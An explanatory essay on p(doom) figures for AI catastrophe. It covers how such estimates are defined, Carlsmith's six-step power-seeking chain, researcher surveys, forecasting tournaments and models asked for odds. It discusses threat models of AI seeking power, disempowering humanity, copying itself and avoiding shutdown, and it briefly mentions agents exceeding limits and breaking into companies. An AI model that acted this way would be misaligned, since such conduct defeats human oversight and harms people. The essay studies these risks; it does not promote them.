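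L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term p(doom), but he dislikes it. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up timelines at parties, and they then started trading p(doom) instead. He thinks the number serves socially as a "weird astrological sign". A reader answered that Yudkowsky had encouraged the habit with *Death with Dignity*, a 2022 essay that discussed humanity's chances as odds. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about improving the odds and gave no estimate of them.

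### Four things to settle

A p(doom) has a definite meaning only if the speaker specifies the event, the deadline, the conditions, and whether the estimate assumes that people respond to the danger.

Soares means literal extinction, "like the last human drawing the last breath", as he told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Other people count any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, or a permanent loss of control that kills nobody. In *My views on "doom"*, Christiano (2023) distinguished between dying and having a bad future. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover.

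In the comments on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a reader imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who both think that machines will very probably take charge and very probably won't kill everyone. Alice puts her p(doom) at 90 per cent because she counts the loss of control as doom, while Bob puts his at 5 per cent because he counts only deaths. Their numbers differ by a factor of 18, though they expect almost the same future. They disagree about whether that future would be acceptable, which nobody could tell from the numbers alone.

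Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists other meanings, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that we die soon after someone builds a superintelligence. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people often give no time limit.

Of the four, whether people respond is the easiest to overlook. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimistic forecasters must be assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Anyone who cites such a forecast as a reason not to regulate AI has misunderstood it, because the forecaster expected regulation.

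### One forecaster with seven figures

Maria, an invented forecaster, thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that someone will build a superintelligence by 2036 and an 80 per cent chance by 2100. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that governments and companies will respond seriously to the danger before anyone builds one. If they do, she puts the chance of permanently losing control of the machine at 10 per cent, and if they don't, at 50 per cent. If people lose control, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies, and a 50 per cent chance that everyone does.

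For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the harm soon follows the machine, that AI can't cause these disasters in any other way, and that only the first pair of figures depends on the date. Averaged over the two possible responses, Maria's estimate of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence is half of 10 per cent plus half of 50 per cent, or 30 per cent. Her estimate for extinction is half of that, 15 per cent, if someone builds the machine. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 12 per cent by 2100, and multiplying by 0.4 gives 6 per cent by 2036.

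| Event | Deadline | Superintelligence | Serious response | Maria's p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control | None | Assumed | Assumed absent | 50% |
| Permanent loss of control | None | Assumed | As likely as she thinks | 30% |
| Permanent loss of control | 2100 | As likely as she thinks | As likely as she thinks | 24% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | As likely as she thinks | As likely as she thinks | 19% |
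| Extinction | 2100 | As likely as she thinks | As likely as she thinks | 12% |
| Extinction | 2036 | As likely as she thinks | As likely as she thinks | 6% |
| Extinction | 2036 | As likely as she thinks | Assumed | 2% |

Maria could truthfully give the first figure to a campaigner and the last to an investor without changing her mind. If the response she has in mind included a ban, the last figure would be even lower, because a ban would also make it less likely that anyone builds the machine by 2036.

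In June 2026, after someone had misinterpreted his beliefs, Scott Alexander set them out in a similar way in *My AI Opinions* (Alexander 2026). He defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. He would put the chance at 50 per cent if companies cared about safety only as far as normal commercial incentives push them. If the first AIs spare humanity, he sees a further 30 per cent chance that something else, such as a war or an abhorrent regime, permanently curtails humanity's potential. Adding 30 per cent of the remaining 80 to the first 20 gives 44 per cent. His p(doom) is therefore 20, 44 or 50 per cent, depending on the question, and all three figures assume that some AI passes the point of no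 return.

### What kind of probability it is

A p(doom) can only be a personal probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes that doom will happen, because there are no records of superintelligence from which to calculate it. *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that a person who says 20 per cent doesn't mean that doom has happened in a fifth of similar cases. By contrast, in 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six, and Cosmos Institute notes that anyone could check his sums.

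Personal probabilities still have to be consistent with each other. For example, Maria can't think extinction more likely by 2036 than by 2100. A person's number also depends on whether it takes other people's opinions into account. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50 per cent, but that he lowered his estimate to between 10 and 20 per cent after allowing for the views of others.

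Economists often measure belief by the bets people will accept. If Maria thinks an event has a 20 per cent chance, she should be willing to pay up to $20 for a ticket worth $100 if it happens. But a ticket that pays out on human extinction is worthless even to someone who is certain of extinction. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* explains that a betting price also depends on how much people will value the money in each outcome. A homeowner may pay $500 to insure a $300,000 house that has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down, although the average loss is $300. Caplan avoided part of the problem by paying Yudkowsky up front, but whether someone takes such a bet still depends partly on how much they want the cash now.

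Scoring forecasts of extinction doesn't work well either. The economist Tim Harford, in a *Financial Times* column in September 2026, recalled that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made vague experts accountable by having them define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait. One common score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10 per cent chance and another gives it 1 per cent. If humanity survives, they score 0.01 and 0.0001. If it doesn't, nobody can calculate the scores, so the lower forecast gets the better score whenever scoring is possible.

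Survival would also be very weak evidence about which of these two people was right, because one gave it a 90 per cent chance and the other 99. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Her objection applies to moderate forecasts like these and to those with no deadline, but survival into 2037 would be strong evidence against a 99.9 per cent forecast of catastrophe by 2036.

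Forecasters can instead predict smaller disasters and earlier steps. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock that forecasts AI disasters that cost at least a billion pounds or kill at least a thousand people, which would leave survivors to check the forecasts. These may not tell us much about a takeover, since an AI that causes expensive accidents can't necessarily outwit everybody. In his post, Alexander predicts earlier steps, giving a 25 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and even odds of a frightening "warning shot" before the point of no return. People can score both predictions if he defines them carefully enough, though neither would directly test his 20 per cent estimate.

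### What prominent people have said

| Person | Date | Words | Event | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Nate Soares | September 2025 | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | Extinction | No deadline; if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Not defined | None |
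| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | A "20% chance" that the first AIs past the point of no return "will want to eliminate the human population" | In effect, extinction | No deadline; if AI passes that point |
| Evan Hubinger | 8 September 2026 | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" | AI kills all humans | September 2036 |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" | Permanent loss of control | No deadline; if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment |
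| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported in September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Not defined | None |

Lists of p(doom) values often give Yudkowsky more than 95 per cent, but his book makes a claim about what would happen if someone built a superintelligent machine and gives no probability, as *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* points out. That claim can't be compared with Amodei's 25 per cent, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds such a machine and may cover disasters far short of extinction. Hinton told the BBC, in the interview Harford quotes, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Of the six, only Hubinger gave both a clear event and a deadline.

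### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's figure

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same day that Coxon was right, in a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also gave his own figure and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon too. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online, and did not say how he thought a later system might kill everyone.

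People soon confused the two posts. Coxon had given no probability, but L'Express attributed the 10 per cent to him. The Irish Times also credited the figure to the "whistleblower" and moved the deadline to 2030. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, but its summary gives the deadline as "this decade". If Hubinger's 10 per cent by September 2036 were spread evenly over the ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4 per cent. He would presumably put it lower, since he expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet.

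Coxon's post had 164.8 million views by the time Tom's Guide published *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Jan Leike's similar complaint on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) suggests that Americans were readier to listen because they had turned against the industry's data centres in the previous months. He also mentions what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against his claim.

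Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Many others saw Hubinger's post as a blunder or a sales pitch, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport treated it as a threat in a piece titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. *We're all going to die?* describes a "bidding war" in which people quoted higher and higher odds from other famous people.

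Axios compared Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. It added that in a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That is true, and Hubinger has no equivalent of the crash records Boeing could use. But a sincere belief of 10 per cent should affect a person's choices as much as a measured 10 per cent would, so the public was right to ask why someone who holds that belief is helping to build AI.

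### Whether the numbers help

Harford thinks there are serious conversations to have about regulating AI and preventing it from killing everyone, but he asks whether swapping p(doom) figures starts such conversations or is just "a good way to avoid them". He describes a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops. Their forecast could have been exactly right and still useless to them. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that panic over such forecasts is dangerous because frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety.

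One reply is that words are even less clear than numbers. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends giving a range, such as 5 to 30 per cent, because people mean different things by "probably" or "very unlikely". Good evidence for this comes from American intelligence analysts, who agreed in 1951 to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*). How reassuring this is depends on how likely the reader thinks nuclear war is.

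*It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this* prefers the standards of proof used in American courts, such as "clear and convincing", because percentages imply more precision than intuition has. But a wide range of percentages also avoids false precision, and two people can compare their ranges. Numbers show how much people disagree better than words do, if they are estimating the same event. Alice and Bob were estimating different events, and would have learned more from a few sentences about what each expected.

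Harford is therefore right about the bare number. The events of September only partly support him. The exchange of odds did become a contest, but it also helped bring the subject before senators who had ignored it for years. Coxon's post, which reached the most people, gave no odds.

Yudkowsky would rather people asked one another what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. This could avoid some pointless argument, because another of Hanania's readers says that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for much the same response. But several people who read Yudkowsky's suggestion asked whose policy he meant, and they couldn't answer his question without first choosing a number, because "prevent" could mean cutting the risk to 10 per cent, 1 per cent or zero.

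## How the estimates are made, and why they disagree

After settling on an event and a deadline, people estimate the probability in different ways. Some break the argument for doom into steps and multiply the probabilities of each. Others poll experts, run forecasting tournaments or, most recently, ask AI systems. Typical answers range from below 1 per cent to about 30 per cent, and much of that range comes from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

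### Multiplying the steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, worked out the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered only disasters in which AI systems seek power for themselves and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He estimated the probability of each step towards such a disaster, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

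| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
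| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the third step hardest to judge. He expected developers to have great difficulty making a powerful system fully safe by selecting for good behaviour without directly controlling its goals. But he also thought that testing would reveal many faults, and that the threat of lawsuits and regulation would discourage companies from releasing doubtful systems. On the fifth step, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from losing control of the world.

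In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Faster progress in AI can't easily explain the whole increase, because even if the first two steps were certain, the product would be only 9.9 per cent. He had probably also become more pessimistic about whether people would build safe systems or correct unsafe ones.

He warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. When he put low and high values into every step, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also said that he discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom were in that group because they worried about it.

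### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

Yudkowsky thinks long chains of this sort mislead people, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump even odds at each and arrived at about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination.

One problem is that people struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his estimated chance at the fifth should rise. People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If ten steps each have a 95 per cent chance, the product is 60 per cent, but a cautious person who puts each at 80 per cent gets 11 per cent. A disaster may also happen by a route that skips one of the steps.

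Carlsmith accepted the last point and called his figure a lower bound, to which he would add a percentage point or two. In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he answered the wider objection by saying that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things it requires. He also tried a version with only three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admitted this was a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

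A commenter on the same draft pointed out that a 5 per cent chance of disaster means 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was "an awful lot of confidence". Soares similarly objects that Carlsmith made disaster depend on a series of conditions, when it might be more natural to think of many separate routes to it. The forecaster Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues on *AI 2027*, makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Humanity might reach 2070 unharmed and still be in danger, but he thinks Carlsmith's framing leads people to ask whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask whether it will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

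A chain for survival could be as long as Carlsmith's. Suppose humanity survives only if researchers learn to align a superintelligence, the leading company applies what they learn, its rivals do the same, nobody steals a system and strips out its safeguards, and all this remains true for decades. At 70 per cent for each condition, the chance of survival is 17 per cent. The two chains cannot both be complete accounts of the same future, because 5 per cent for disaster and 17 per cent for survival leave 78 per cent for neither.

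Carlsmith's chain assumes that things go well unless several things go wrong, while the survival chain assumes that they go badly unless several things go right. Neither assumption is neutral, so anyone who uses one chain should also try the other and explain the difference between the results. The events of 2026 give some support to each. The laboratories had trouble keeping their agents within limits, which makes Carlsmith's 40 per cent for his third step look low, but their reaction to the Hugging Face attack fits his expectation that early failures would prompt people to respond.

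Each number in a chain is uncertain, and people disagree about how to allow for that. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, modelled the uncertainty in every step and reached a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. Readers of the forum version argued over whether Bates had used the right kind of average. If a chain has two steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, the product is equally likely to be 1, 9, 9 or 81 per cent. The simple average is 25 per cent, but the geometric mean (the fourth root of all four multiplied together) is only 9. The simple average is the better guide to how worried to be, because it gives the overall chance of disaster across the four cases. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining several people's opinions, where one extreme answer can dominate a simple average.

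### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, where Katja Grace is lead researcher, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10 per cent response rate, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

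AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave one of at least 25 per cent.

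Researchers seem to have become more worried, though probably by less than the doubled median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, and only slightly more than half of the respondents said 10 per cent or more, so the median would have been lower if a few had chosen 5 per cent instead. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 per cent in 2023.

People also change the question when they repeat an estimate. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view as roughly a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone if people keep developing it. The researchers' 10 per cent also covered futures in which people lose control but survive, and AI Impacts did not tell them to assume that development would continue.

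The low response rate is a more serious problem. It was 15 per cent in 2023, and a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of that year's edition, suspected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI had been less likely to open the survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took steps to limit this bias and compared how often different groups of researchers took part. Such comparisons can't show the opinions of people who never replied, only that some groups, such as students or Europeans, were more likely to reply. If only a quarter of the people who ignored the 2024 invitation would have said 10 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent instead of 51.

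Some of the people missing from the survey may be worried about AI. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because they publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. These researchers know the newest systems best, but they also earn their living from those systems.

Wording can change the answers by decades. In 2024 the respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The 56-year gap suggests that many researchers don't have settled views about the long-term future. However, Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has asked about extinction using several wordings and received similar answers.

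Researchers can also give extinction a high probability without spending much time thinking about it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Of more than 3,700 answers, nearly a quarter mentioned misuse or other bad uses, and only about 3 per cent mentioned existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping to spread false information, against 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers make it hard to describe AI researchers as a profession living in fear, though a person can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10 per cent chance and worry more about disinformation today.

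### Asking people who work on the danger

People who work on AI safety give higher numbers. *Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) covers a survey that Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, of whom 44 (38 per cent) answered. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 20 per cent for this happening because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and 30 per cent for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

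A commenter noted that these figures were higher than those in three earlier anonymous surveys with roughly similar questions. The outcome Bensinger asked about was unusually broad, since a future could be drastically worse than the best possible one and still be pleasant to live in. His respondents had also chosen to work on the problem. They know the arguments well, but most of them were convinced before they took the job, so a survey of them would probably find high estimates even if the arguments were weak.

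Interviews with AI company staff have the same weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, has recorded conversations with 22 current and former employees of leading laboratories. In the first twelve published, Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10 per cent. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative.

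### The persuasion tournament

Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, are an alternative to specialists. In the summer and autumn of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, brought together 89 of them and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams and then revised them. Since nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, the Institute rewarded people partly for predicting what the other participants would say.

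The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 12 per cent among experts and about 2 per cent among superforecasters. Individual answers varied far more. Even excluding seven people who put the risk of extinction by AI at exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from under one in a million to 37 per cent. Journalists sometimes report only one group's figure. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), for example, gives the tournament's estimate of extinction by AI as "near 3 per cent" and omits the superforecasters' figure, which was about eight times lower.

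Months of argument hardly brought the experts and superforecasters closer, although the Institute had designed the tournament to encourage persuasion. Some participants dropped out, so the final figures come only from people willing to keep arguing for months. About four in ten of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. The gap between 3 and 0.38 per cent may therefore come partly from differences in social circles as well as expertise.

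In 2025 the Institute checked the short-range forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long run. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. On average, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

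These results make the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent less reassuring, because people who expect AI to advance slowly will see less danger from it before 2100. But the results don't show that the experts' 3 per cent was right. An AI that wins medals in mathematics may still be easy to control, and none of the Institute's short-range questions could test whether people would lose control of a superintelligence.

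### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the answers panel members gave between 19 May and 10 June. They estimated how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. The Institute asked for separate estimates for different speeds of progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by then. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

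If AI progresses slowly, the median expert gave the catastrophe a 0.08 per cent chance by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If it progresses rapidly, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. In the rapid case, the median expert gave a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100, so these experts think AI would account for about two-thirds of the danger of mass death.

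Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed adds danger because it leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster saw a 70 per cent chance. Superforecasters' low figures for extinction therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is safe.

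Combining the forecasts means weighting each one by how likely that speed of progress is. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier round the average expert gave slow progress a 28 per cent chance and rapid progress 23 per cent, which leaves 49 per cent for something in between. If the risk by 2100 were 5 per cent in the middle case, the overall risk would be about 5.3 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the 5 per cent is invented and a commenter argued that the Institute had misreported the answers about speed.

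The comparison between slow and rapid progress is also weaker evidence about causes than it seems. In a world where AI advances quickly, governments may also be in an arms race, and the experts' estimates may include the danger from that race as well as from AI's speed. Slowing AI without ending the race might then reduce the risk by less than a factor of five.

Ordinary experts and the worried believers disagree partly because they expect progress at different speeds. The median expert's estimate rises fivefold when the Institute tells experts to assume rapid progress. But even then, the median expert thinks a catastrophe of this size probably won't happen, which is far from Yudkowsky's view.

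### A panel on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had more alarming headlines but asked about much smaller disasters. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, the experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. With reasonable and affordable precautions, five kinds were still above 10 per cent, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

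A catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage. Carlsmith's report puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so an AI accident could count as a catastrophe even if it cost less than Katrina. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030 at only 1 per cent, even with rapid progress. The two panels' estimates are compatible, because a large financial loss is much more likely than hundreds of millions of deaths.

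The researchers warned against adding the 18 figures together because the categories overlap, according to GlobeNewswire (2026). If each of the 18 risks had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. If the same event would set off all of them together, the chance would be 10 per cent. The true chance could be almost anywhere between those two figures, and we can't tell where from the study.

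### Asking the machines

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. When AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Asked to choose a likely cause from four options, the models chose loss of control 88 per cent of the time.

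The models' answers can't be counted as 241 separate pieces of evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same text. That text probably included AI Impacts' surveys, and 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Developers also train models in what to say about sensitive subjects. Kauk warns that the models may give people the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. He also found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher risk estimates, rising from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. That might be due to better judgement or equally to closer familiarity with what worried people have written.

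Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, reports that the AI systems companies build specifically for forecasting now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But AI systems did significantly worse about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Nobody yet knows how well they forecast events decades away.

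AI forecasters also underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. In the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Alexander counts this among their failures. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when AI does things for the first time every few months. Some experts think the forecasters just had a run of bad luck, because surprises about AI tend to come together. Alexander asked the Institute's researchers whether it would help to tell a forecasting system to assume that people like Yudkowsky are right about the speed of progress. They said the system just raises its estimates for everything to do with AI without working out what would follow.

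### Why informed people stay apart

The estimates look less contradictory when one sets out who was answering and what they were estimating.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Humanity permanently loses power to AI | 2070 | About 5%, later more than 10% |
| Published AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
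| AI safety researchers, 2021 | A future drastically worse than it could have been | None | 20% or 30%, depending on the cause named |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Death of more than a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Different events and deadlines can't explain all the disagreement, because the experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a second project in 2023, which Rosenberg and colleagues described the following year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both sides read each other's best arguments, debated for weeks and looked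 for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds.

At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.1 per cent. By the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. The most useful question they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether independent testers would discover, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The two sides expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

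The sceptics knew the arguments and expected AI to become powerful eventually. They put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two groups differed mainly in how they think about evidence. The sceptics started from how rarely the world changes suddenly and wanted strong evidence before moving far from that. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments about what a superintelligence would do.

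This helps explain why the 2022 tournament changed so few minds. Someone who thinks an argument such as instrumental convergence should change an estimate a hundredfold will respond to new facts about AI very differently from someone who thinks no untested argument should change it more than twofold. But twenty-two people can't represent everyone who disagrees about AI, and they finished before AI agents began breaking into companies.

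### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these methods can produce a number a government should act on. In October 2026 they reposted their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* because, they wrote, current estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

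An inductive estimate uses past cases, as when an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the proposed substitutes, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extending the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low estimate, but only of the risk from today's technology, which isn't what people fear.

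A deductive estimate uses a reliable model of how something works. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief searches six plaster busts for a jewel hidden in one of them. Holmes knows how the thief will search, so he can calculate the exact odds of catching him. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids in a similar way, since they know roughly how often rocks of various sizes hit the Earth and understand the physics of an impact. Nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence. Carlsmith chose each probability in his chain by judgement, even though the chain looks like a deduction.

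That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses presented as numbers. A forecaster's good record is little help, because it comes from common events and is almost no evidence of skill with rare ones. Suppose a forecaster always gives a 1 per cent chance to disasters whose real chance is 1 in 10,000. This exaggerates the risk a hundredfold but adds only about 0.0001 to the forecaster's average squared error, which is far too little to notice.

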